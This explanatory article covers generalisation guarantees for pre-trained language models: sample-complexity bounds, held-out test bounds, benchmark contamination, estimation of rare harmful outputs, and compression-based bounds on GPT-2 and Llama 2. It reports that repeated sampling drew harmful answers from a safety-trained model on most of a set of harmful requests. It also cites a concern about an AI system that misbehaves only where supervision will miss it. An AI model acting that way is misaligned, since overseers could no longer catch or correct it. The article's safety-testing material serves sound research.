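# Generalisation guarantees for pre-trained foundation models: sample complexity, distribution shift and adversarial robustness

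## What a generalisation guarantee is and why pre-trained models need one

A generalisation guarantee is a proved limit on how badly a trained model can do on data it has not seen. Statisticians have proved such limits for simple classifiers since the 1970s. They are harder to prove for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots.

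### Pre-training, loss and risk

The first stage, pre-training, needs no labelled answers. A developer collects a large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers usually measure its error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6 nats, and it is zero only if the probability was one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to reduce the average loss. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on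 a much smaller set of examples for a particular use, such as sorting complaints or answering medical questions.

The empirical risk is a model's average loss on its training sample. The population risk is its expected loss on the distribution that the sample came from, which nobody can compute directly because that would require unlimited fresh data. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. A program that stored every training sentence and looked up the continuation would have an empirical risk near zero but be useless on new sentences, so its gap would be large.

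In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) attributes the difficulty of guaranteeing generalisation to the fact that training chooses the model after seeing the data. If the model were fixed beforehand, ordinary statistics would be enough, because its average error on the sample would approach its true average error as the sample grew. A trained model is instead evaluated on the same data used to choose it.

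### The standard form

The usual guarantee looks like this:

Pr[ R(h) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the population risk R(h) is at most ε. Here h is the trained model (h for "hypothesis"), ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The number of training examples is m.

The probability in the guarantee concerns the draw of the training sample. If δ is 0.05, a developer who repeated the whole process on fresh samples would get a model with error above ε at most one time in twenty. ε, rather than δ, limits the share of users who get a wrong answer. Learning theorists call this form of guarantee "probably approximately correct", where δ accounts for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately". A generalisation bound is any proved upper limit of this kind, whether on the risk or on the gap. The sample complexity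 is the number of examples needed to reach a given ε with a given δ.

### Choosing among 1,000 rules

Suppose a bank wants a machine that tells genuine banknotes from forged ones. Before looking at any notes, its engineers write down 1,000 candidate rules. One of these rules is always right, but nobody knows which. The engineers plan to collect m notes that an expert has labelled genuine or forged, test every rule on all of them, and adopt any one rule that makes no mistakes. How large must m be for the bank to be 95% confident that the adopted rule is wrong on at most 1% of notes?

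Take a single bad rule, meaning one that errs on more than 1% of notes. It gets one random note right with probability below 0.99, and m independent notes right with probability below 0.99^m, which is less than e^(−0.01m). There are at most 999 bad rules. The chance that at least one of them survives the trial is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is below 1,000 × e^(−0.01m). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives

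m = (ln 1000 + ln 20) / 0.01 = (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.01 ≈ 990.

The 20 is 1/δ. Zhao proves the general version, m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε, where |H| is the number of candidate rules and ε is the tolerated error. Because m depends on the logarithm of |H|, a list of a million rules would raise it only to about 1,680. But m is inversely proportional to ε, so cutting the tolerated error from 1% to one in a million, with the original list, would raise m to 9.9 million.

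Assuming a perfect rule was generous. Without one, the bank has to estimate every rule's error rate instead of only eliminating the bad rules, and the formula for the number of notes uses ε squared: m = (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²). For the same list and confidence, estimating each rule's error rate to within one percentage point takes about 53,000 notes. Language models fall under this harder case because no model predicts natural text perfectly.

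### When a bound is vacuous

The possible parameter settings of a neural network also form a list of candidates, though a very long one. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that count is about 11 billion. With ten billion independent examples, the generous formula gives an upper bound of 111% on the model's error, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

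That bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but guarantees nothing better than random guessing. The VC dimension, the standard measure of a model's capacity in classical theory, is subtler than a list of the model's settings, but Zhao finds that it has the same problem, because its bound becomes informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also attributes the failure of classical bounds on language models largely to the models' immense number of parameters.

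For next-token prediction, the threshold is the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that loss is 10.8 nats. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound for this model from the internal features it uses, whereas older methods counted parameters. The bound is 10.3 nats with a calibration sample of 200,000, just under the threshold, but 13.9 nats with a sample of 32,000, which makes it vacuous. The model's measured loss is 5.1 nats in both cases, so a non-vacuous bound can still be far above the measured loss. A loss of 10.3 nats is equivalent to guessing evenly among some 29,000 tokens, while 5.1 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 165.

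### Three ways to stretch the promise

People who ask for a guarantee on a foundation model usually want more than the standard form provides. They may want it to hold after fewer examples, on a different distribution from the training data, or against an adversary who picks the input. To see how much these differ, suppose the bank's machine meets its guarantee and errs on exactly 1% of notes at head office.

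If the engineers start from a list of only seven rules, the formula gives 1% error at 95% confidence with 500 notes instead of 990, provided the perfect rule is still on the list. Earlier experience could have shortened the list, and people hope pre-training does roughly the same for a new task. But even a single rule needs about 300 trials without a mistake to support a claim of 1% error at that confidence. The guarantee still applies to random notes from the same source.

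Suppose the machine makes a mistake on every worn note from one old printing and on no others. These notes make up 1% of the notes at head office and 30% at a branch near the border, so moving the machine to the branch raises its error from 1% to 30%. The original guarantee is still correct, but only for head office. Researchers call a change like this in the mix of notes a distribution shift.

The forger poses a harder problem because he buys the same machine, tries designs at home until one passes, and prints only that one. The machine then errs on every note he makes. To cover this case, the bank would need an upper bound on the robust risk, which is the average loss when the adversary makes the most damaging alteration to each input within stated limits.

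More training data from head office would not solve either of these last two problems. It might cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, but at any rate above zero the machine still gets some notes wrong, and a new branch may receive many of them, or a forger may search for them. Zhao states that the classical bounds do not address distribution shift, adversarial robustness or transfer to new tasks.

### Why anyone wants a guarantee

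Infinitely many functions match any training set but differ elsewhere, as *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out. Biases built into the training procedure and the architecture determine which one the model learns. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, treats how the training algorithm selects among these functions as one of the field's central puzzles. A good fit to the training data is also not enough to show that a model will generalise. Zhao recounts experiments in which Zhang and colleagues gave deep networks real inputs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the labels almost perfectly, although no pattern linked them to the inputs.

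Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a small example in which the functions diverge. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the model prompts that already broke the order rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it still completed them with matching counts. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with 0% for an untrained model. Two further models had an extra training signal that pushed them towards or away from matching the counts on such prompts. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss, but their scores on the broken prompts differed widely.

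This result is a good reason to want a guarantee, but it also shows a limit of the usual kind. The broken prompts have zero probability under the training distribution, so they contribute nothing to the population risk. Even a perfect guarantee on that risk would have applied equally to all three models, without determining how they behave on "abaa".

Another reason is that some uses need approval before deployment. Aviation has gone furthest in putting the demand for a guarantee in writing. Issue 02 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) Concept Paper sets out what applicants should show for machine learning in safety-related systems. EASA defines a generalisation bound in the same epsilon-delta form as above, applied to the gap, and asks applicants to verify their anticipated bounds on test data. Robustness in adverse conditions is a separate objective, with its own test cases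 for out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, so EASA too distinguishes it from generalisation. A two-year research project managed by EASA made "generalisation guarantee" one of its three technical themes. In November 2025 the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act.

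This has limited bearing on foundation models. Issue 02 covers only part of machine learning and leaves generative language models to later work. Even within that scope, EASA concedes that the bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds from a held-out test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity.

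A model with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 errors over a million queries, which may be tolerable in a tool that drafts emails. AISI is concerned with medicine, law and similar settings, where a single error could do substantial harm, and with attackers who can steer a model into its rare bad states. Good average behaviour offers little assurance against such attackers, because they don't have to use the inputs over which the average is taken.

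### The case for doing without

Developers have built large language models largely without theorems. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe engineering success as well ahead of understanding. Developers rely on measurement instead. Scaling laws, the power-law curves that relate a model's loss to its parameters, data or compute, let them forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones. Kaplan and colleagues published such curves in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. AISI describes the relationships as precise but adds that nobody has a mechanistic explanation for them.

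The same approach works for choosing data. Gan and colleagues describe a "data mixing law" that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024: the loss on text domain i is c_i + k_i × exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j), where r_j is the share of source j in the training mix, and c_i, k_i and t_ij are constants fitted on small, short training runs. The fitted formula predicts how a larger model will perform when trained on untried mixes. This saves money, but the law is based on experiments and has no proof.

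The sceptic can add that the theorems wrongly assume that training examples are independent and come from a single distribution. Gan and colleagues note that web text does not fit this assumption, because it comes from many different sources and near-copies are common enough that developers routinely remove them before training.

Theorists have two replies. The first is to repair the premise by modelling how text arises. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes a statistical model of text and proves bounds for deep transformers under it, in terms of the architecture, the vocabulary size, and the number and length of documents. These bounds are only as good as the model of text, and the paper acknowledges that guarantees for transformers remain less understood than those for simpler networks. The second reply is that the pessimism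 relies on the wrong theorems. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that decades-old bounds already cover models with billions of parameters if one measures a model's complexity by its compressed size instead of its parameter count. He adds that later work has adapted these bounds to dependence between tokens, and that they are consistent with the scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues.

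The sceptics are right about the history, and measurement may well be enough for a product whose errors do little harm and whose users resemble those in the test set. It is less useful for the applications that prompted the demand for guarantees. A scaling law extrapolates the average loss on text like the training text, and any error bars on the forecast depend on the curve keeping its shape at sizes nobody has trained. It does not predict how well the model will perform at the branch near the border or against the forger.

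## Stating the claim and what a held-out test already proves

A developer can prove a generalisation bound by testing a finished model on fresh examples and applying a short calculation to the score. EASA's advice to rely on held-out test sets for large networks is based on this calculation. The bound covers only the claim the developer fixed before the test, including its distribution, unit of data, loss and confidence level.

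### Choices to make before the test

Suppose an insurer plans to use a language model to answer customers' questions, and wants to promise that at most 5% of the answers are wrong. The meaning of the promise depends on how the insurer samples questions. Say 1% of customers send half of all questions, and the model gets 9% of their questions wrong and 1% of everyone else's. If the insurer samples from all questions, the error rate is 5%. If it picks customers at random and takes one question from each, the rate is about 1.1%.

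The unit of data matters as much. Suppose a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and writes 500 tokens per conversation. If the mistakes are independent, 39% of conversations contain at least one. The share is 50% if no conversation contains more than one mistake, and 0.1% if the mistakes cluster as tightly as possible. A bound on the error per token is compatible with all three. The unit also determines the sample size. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the safe count for 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each is 1,000 independent examples, not a million.

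The simplest bounds need a loss with a known maximum. Scoring each answer as right or wrong satisfies this, because the loss is always 0 or 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum (a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 nats), so it has to be capped before these bounds apply.

Even with a yes-or-no loss, the way answers are sampled and counted can change the result greatly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and had an automated judge grade the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the most likely token at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the same requests produced at least one. Both figures depend on the judge,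 so a bound built on them would limit how often the judge finds harm, which may differ from how often harm occurs.

The last choice is the confidence level, 1 − δ. *On generalisation and learning* (Guedj, 2026) describes δ as the probability of being misled by the training set. In a held-out test, δ is the probability of being misled by the test set instead.

### From a test score to a bound

Let R be the model's true error rate on the chosen distribution, and R̂ the share of n test questions that it gets wrong. The insurer fixes the model first and then draws the questions independently. By luck, the questions may be easier than usual and R̂ may come out too low. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the chance of this:

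Pr[ R − R̂ ≥ t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The proof uses the fact that, for any positive number s, R − R̂ reaches t exactly when e^(s(R − R̂)) reaches e^(st). A positive quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Because the questions are independent, the average of e^(s(R − R̂)) is a product of n factors, one for each question. Each score is 0 or 1, so each factor is at most e^(s²/8n²). The probability that R − R̂ reaches t is therefore at most e^(s²/8n − st). Choosing s = 4nt minimises this bound and gives the formula.

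Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin to add to the measured error:

t = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.00 / 2,000) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. If the model gets 80 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the insurer can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 11.9%. To claim a limit of 5%, the insurer would need the model to get no more than 11 questions wrong.

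The number of parameters does not appear in the formula because the insurer chose its model before drawing the questions. The insurer's case is the same as the bank's would be with only one rule on its list.

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and reducing it to one point takes about 15,000. Raising the confidence level is much less demanding. With the same 1,000 questions, the margin is 4.8 points at 99% confidence and 8.3 points if the insurer accepts only a one-in-a-million chance of being misled.

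### When the test finds no failures

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare failures, because it adds 3.9 points even when the model makes no mistakes. The bank's calculation for a single bad rule gives a tighter one. If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is below e^(−pn), which is under 5% whenever p is above ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 trials.

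Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications from an operation after treating more than 30 patients.

For a model in heavy use, the numbers quickly become large:

| Clean trials | Failure rate proved at 95% confidence | Failures a day that the bound allows at a billion uses |
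|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is a realistic figure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Proving a failure rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails, and still allows an average of up to 1,000 failures a day. Even at an average of one failure a day, 63% of days would contain at least one. For a 95% chance of a day with none, the rate would have to be about one in 20 billion. Proving that would take about 58 billion trials with no failures, which is nearly two months of traffic at a billion uses a day.

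Someone also has to check the answers. At one minute each, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automated judge is faster, but if it misses half of all failures, n trials with no detected failures prove only that the failure rate is at most 6/n, rather than 3/n.

### How test bounds fail in practice

The proof requires a model that does not depend on the test questions. Models trained on web text often break this condition because their training data contains the questions or close variants, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. Web scrapers may collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reproduce its problems. Fine-tuning data may include similar questions with answers, and some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores. Paraphrases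 and translations also count as contamination, so a search for exact copies can miss much of it.

Suppose a model's error rate on new questions is 20%, but it has memorised the answers to 16% of the test. Its measured error falls to about 16.8%, which is still just close enough for the 3.9-point margin to cover the true rate. If it has memorised 90% of the test, the measured error is about 2%, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that the true rate is at most 5.9%. A larger test from the same source would mislead the insurer more, because the margin would shrink while the bias stayed the same.

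Both percentages are plausible. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites Meta's report on its Llama 2 models, which found contamination in over 16% of the samples in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 finding of up to 91.8% on popular benchmarks. These figures measure how much of a test overlaps with training data, and a model may not have memorised everything it saw. *MMBench-Live* also reports that in controlled experiments by Kocyigit and colleagues in 2025, even limited contamination inflated scores significantly, and more so for larger models. Contamination can therefore also distort comparisons between models of different sizes.

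Writing new test questions after training ends protects only the current model from contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that people soon copy new benchmarks into repositories and forums, where the next round of scraping collects them. Restricting access may not be enough either, since a test can still reach a new model through aggregated data sets or training on another model's outputs.

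A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nothing leaks. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. Each version has a true error rate of 8%, and the versions make their mistakes independently. The lowest measured error rate would be a little over 5%. If the developer releases that version and reports its measured error rate, the 3.9-point margin no longer holds with 95% confidence.

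The proof is easy to repair if the developer fixed all k versions before the test. Adding up the chances that each version's score is misleading, as the bank did for its rules, replaces 1/δ with k/δ in the formula. For 1,000 versions, the margin grows from 3.9 to 7.0 points. But developers usually look at each score and use it to decide what to try next. Suppose they learn only whether each change helped. After 100 such answers, their work could have led to any of 2^100 models, and a margin that covers all of them is 19 points. This is a worst case, and ordinary development probably does much less damage. But without a record of how often a team consulted its test set, nobody can calculate the right margin. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping a second test set unopened until the end.

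Finally, even a clean and unused test can contain questions unlike the ones users ask. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If the insurer's staff write tidy test questions and its customers write hurried ones, the bound applies only to questions like those the staff wrote.

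### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Since running 3 million graded trials is often impractical, researchers have looked for ways to estimate a failure rate from far fewer. Wu and Hilton call this low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given a model, a precisely specified distribution of prompts and a yes-or-no property of the output, the task is to estimate how often the property occurs when it is too rare to turn up in a random sample.

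Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compared four methods on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted the model as failing when it ranked one particular token first. For each of eight distributions of prompts, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. Each method was then limited to computation equal to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that few runs, plain sampling would nearly always return zero.

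Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from an altered distribution that makes the target token more common, then weight each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's original probability and q(x) its altered one. On average, the weights exactly correct for the alteration. One method adjusts each position in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly produce the target token.

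The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which does not require finding any failing prompts. They fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary prompts, then calculate how much of the distribution's tail lies in the failure region. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones.

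In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, both importance-sampling methods beat the recombination method, and the bell curve did barely better than giving the same answer every time. ARC is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because failing prompts may be impossible to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

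The ranking is less reliable than it looks. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no one would have in real use. Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, the worst kind of error for a safety test. Parulekar and Liu also proposed a new extrapolation method. It generally did better than recombination when over- and underestimates were penalised equally, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tends to overestimate. The benchmark's "true" values are also imprecise for very small probabilities. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3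 billion prompts produce only about four hits, so the standard error is about 48%.

The setting is also far from practice. The prompts consist of independent tokens, and a developer who feared a single output token could block it. Other work studies full answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweight the results. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.6%. Liu and colleagues sample from the original model. They periodically copy the partly written answers that look likely to end in failure and drop some of the others, using weights that keep the total probability unchanged.

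Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to a larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

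None of these estimates comes with a guarantee like that of the 3/n rule. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average, but so is the estimate from plain sampling. If the true rate is one in a million, 1,000 ordinary samples give an estimate of zero 99.9% of the time and a thousandfold overestimate nearly all the rest of the time. Hoeffding's inequality can turn an importance-sampling estimate into a bound only if the weights have a ceiling, and the weights multiply from token to token. Even if the unsafe model gave every token at least half the probability the original model gave it, the ceiling after 20 tokens would be about a million, and the resulting bound would be useless. Parulekar and Liu accordingly present their own method as a diagnostic, not a certification.

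ARC hopes eventually to calculate a network's failure rate from its weights, without running it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested this approach only on simple networks with random, untrained weights. There, it sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were 100 times too small to estimate by sampling with similar compute. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists low-probability estimation among the open problems in alignment research. One of AISI's concerns is a system that misbehaves only in the rare cases where human supervision will fail to catch it. A small benchmark would almost certainly miss those cases.

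### What a test cannot give

A test bound applies only to the model that was tested, so the insurer has to test again if it fine-tunes or replaces the model. Before a training run there is nothing to test, so the method cannot help a developer decide whether a planned model will be good enough or how much data it will need.

The bound also doesn't explain why the model succeeds. A model that has learned the insurer's rules and one that relies on a shortcut can have the same score, and therefore the same guarantee. Similarly, Reizinger and colleagues' three models had the same test loss but handled the broken prompts differently. An explanation would have to connect the low error to some property of the model or its training. Bounds computed from the training data are meant to make that connection.

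## Bounding the loss on unseen text by compressing the model

A model's compressibility can explain its low error on new data. If a model predicts its training text well but compresses to a file too small to hold most of that text, it must rely on regularities that new text is likely to share. Learning theorists turn this idea into a generalisation bound that needs only the training data, called an Occam bound after William of Ockham, who is associated with a preference for simple explanations.

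### From file size to a bound

Suppose the bank tests its 1,000 rules on 1,000 notes and wants margins for the rules' error rates that all hold together with 95% confidence. If it divides δ equally among the rules, every margin is 7.0 percentage points. It could instead, before seeing any notes, give half of δ to a favourite rule and split the rest equally among the other 999. The favourite's margin would fall to 4.3 points, while the others' would rise only to 7.3.

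The general bound uses the same trick. Let P(h) be the share of candidate h, fixed before anyone sees the data, with all shares adding up to at most 1. Let Δ be the width of the range in which the loss can lie. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ t ] ≤ e^(−2mt²/Δ²)

Now choose a separate t for each candidate, so that the right-hand side equals P(h)δ:

t(h) = Δ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

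The probability that at least one candidate exceeds its margin is at most the sum of P(h)δ over all candidates, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every margin holds at once, including that of the trained model, however it was trained.

File sizes supply the shares. Fix a code in which no complete file is the beginning of another, and toss a fair coin to produce a stream of bits. The stream begins with a particular file of b bits with probability 2^(−b). It can't begin with two different files, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as P(h). Then ln(1/P(h)) is b × ln 2, which is the model's description length L(h) in nats, and the bound becomes

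R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (L(h) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

This derivation follows *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary file may not meet the condition on the code, but putting the file's length before its contents fixes that. By the paper's formula, this adds about 46 nats for a one-gigabyte file.

Such a file has 8 billion bits, so L is about 5.5 billion nats. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a billion training documents give a penalty of √(5.5/2), or about 1.7. This exceeds the maximum loss, so the bound is vacuous even for a model that makes no training errors. A trillion independent examples would reduce the penalty to about 0.05. To get the same penalty from a billion documents, a developer would have to shrink the model to a thousandth of its size, or about one megabyte. The confidence level hardly matters at this scale,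 since reducing the bound's chance of failure to one in a million adds only 14 nats to the 5.5 billion.

The penalty in the Occam bound grows with every stored digit of every parameter, although a network often works about as well when its parameters shift slightly. PAC-Bayes bounds exploit this tolerance. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a probability distribution P over models. Training produces another distribution, Q, and the guarantee covers the average risk of models drawn from Q. In a theorem that McAllester published in 2003 and Maurer tightened in 2004, the penalty is Δ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ), where the KL divergence is the expected log-ratio between Q and P. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, this divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), which gives the Occam bound again apart from a small logarithmic term. A more spread-out Q can have a much smaller penalty. Dziugaite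 and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, optimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained what were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for trained neural networks with more parameters than training examples. Their networks had millions of parameters and were stochastic, so the guarantee applied to randomly drawn weights instead of one fixed network.

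### Documents as the unit

Besides being large, language models are difficult to bound because tokens within a document depend on one another and the cross-entropy loss has no maximum. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with the dependence by treating each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. They used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens. It divides into roughly 9 million chunks of 1,024 tokens and has slightly fewer documents than that. The number of examples, m, is therefore about a thousandth of the number of tokens, but the guarantee applies to new documents from the same source.

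To cap the loss, they mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary, a step they call prediction smoothing:

p_smoothed = (1 − α) × p_model + α/V

Smoothing gives every token a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed ln(V/α), and the width of its range is Δ = ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α). With a vocabulary of 50,000 and α = 0.1, the upper limit is 13.1 nats. Smoothing adds at most 0.11 nats to the loss on any token, because each token keeps at least 90% of its original probability. A smaller α adds less to the loss but raises the upper limit. They tried eight values of α after training and kept the best, which adds only three bits to the model's description.

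Size was the hardest problem. Their solution, SubLoRA, trains the model in a compressible form from the beginning:

1. Start from random weights, which cost almost nothing to describe because a short random seed reproduces them.
2. Change only some of the weight matrices, and make each change the product of two thin matrices. This is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method designed for cheap fine-tuning.
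3. Generate all the entries of the thin matrices from one short vector, using a fixed random projection. Training adjusts only this vector.
4. Quantise the vector, so that each number takes one of a few permitted values, and encode the common values in fewer bits.

For their larger models, they tried vectors of 25,000 and 50,000 numbers, with each number limited to 11 or 17 possible values. A vector of 50,000 numbers with 11 possible values each takes up about 22 kilobytes, compared with about 250 megabytes for the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 Small at 16 bits each.

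Computing the loss on all the training documents would have taken three days on eight graphics processors, so the bound uses the loss on 10,000 documents drawn at random and adds a second Hoeffding margin for the sampling error. Scoring the sample took 45 minutes on one processor. At 95% confidence and α = 0.1, the added margin is about 0.16 nats.

For GPT-2 Small, the resulting bound is 8.4 nats, below the 10.8 nats of random guessing. LoRA without the projection gives 9.1 nats, and the projection without LoRA gives 10.1. Quantising and encoding a normally trained model gives 49 nats, which is vacuous. The method also produced non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters.

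These bounds prove very little about accuracy. The error rate of the model's first choice is at most 96.4%, and if the model may name 100 candidates for each token, its error rate is at most 58.3%. The bounds do depend on real structure in the text, though. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made all the bounds worse, and the one for the first choice became vacuous.

The compression also made the model much worse. Its measured loss on held-out text was 7.3 nats, compared with 3.0 for the normally trained version, which is equivalent to guessing evenly among nearly 1,500 tokens instead of 20. One sample of its writing begins "th he the startedt at its, the a more be power". The guarantee therefore covers a model too poor to be useful, and an ordinary held-out test would have given a tighter guarantee. With 10,000 fresh documents, the same α and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality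 would give an upper limit of about 7.5 nats.

### Tokens as the unit

Counting tokens instead of documents would make m about a thousand times larger, but Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and tokens in the same document are not independent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) derives a token-level bound that does not require independence.

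A language model reads a document one token at a time. At each position, it has an expected loss over the possible next tokens and an actual loss on the token that comes next. The difference between the two is zero on average, whatever text came before, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. A gambler's winnings from fair games are also a martingale, even if he looks at his earlier results before setting each stake.

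Azuma's inequality, from 1967, gives martingales the same kind of exponential limit that Hoeffding's gives sums of independent terms. Hoeffding's proof used independence to split an average into a product of factors, each below a known limit. With dependent tokens, the last factor still obeys its limit given all the earlier tokens, so the proof can replace it with that limit, then do the same for the factor before it, and continue back to the start. The division of δ by file size works as before. The result is

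average expected loss ≤ average training loss + Δ √( (L(h) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Here m is the number of tokens. The amount of smoothing, α, may vary from token to token, so Δ is the root mean square of the individual ranges. Lotfi and colleagues added a small output to the model to set α at each position.

With a thousand times as many examples, a model can have a thousand times the description length for the same penalty, so compression can be much milder. GPT-2 Small, retrained with Monarch matrices, had a bound of 5.3 nats. Monarch matrices replace each weight matrix with two that are mostly zeros and a reshuffling step between them. Quantising the published GPT-2 Small gave a slightly lower bound with no change to its original training, and the quantised model still wrote coherent sentences.

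They then took versions of Meta's Llama 2 already quantised to about two bits per parameter, and computed bounds on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. As a rough calculation, a model with 7 billion parameters at two bits each has a description length of about 9.7 billion nats, so the square-root term is about 0.064. With α = 0.1, the loss has a range of about 12.6 nats, which makes the penalty about 0.8 nats. For 70 billion parameters, the penalty is about 2.5 nats.

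The main bounds from the two papers, which report the loss in bits per token, are as follows:

| Model and compression | Unit | Loss bound, bits | Loss bound, nats | Bound on first-choice error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, SubLoRA | Documents | 12.12 | 8.40 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, SubLoRA | Tokens | 10.49 | 7.27 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, Monarch | Tokens | 7.65 | 5.30 | 75.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, quantised only | Tokens | 7.61 | 5.27 | 74.8% |
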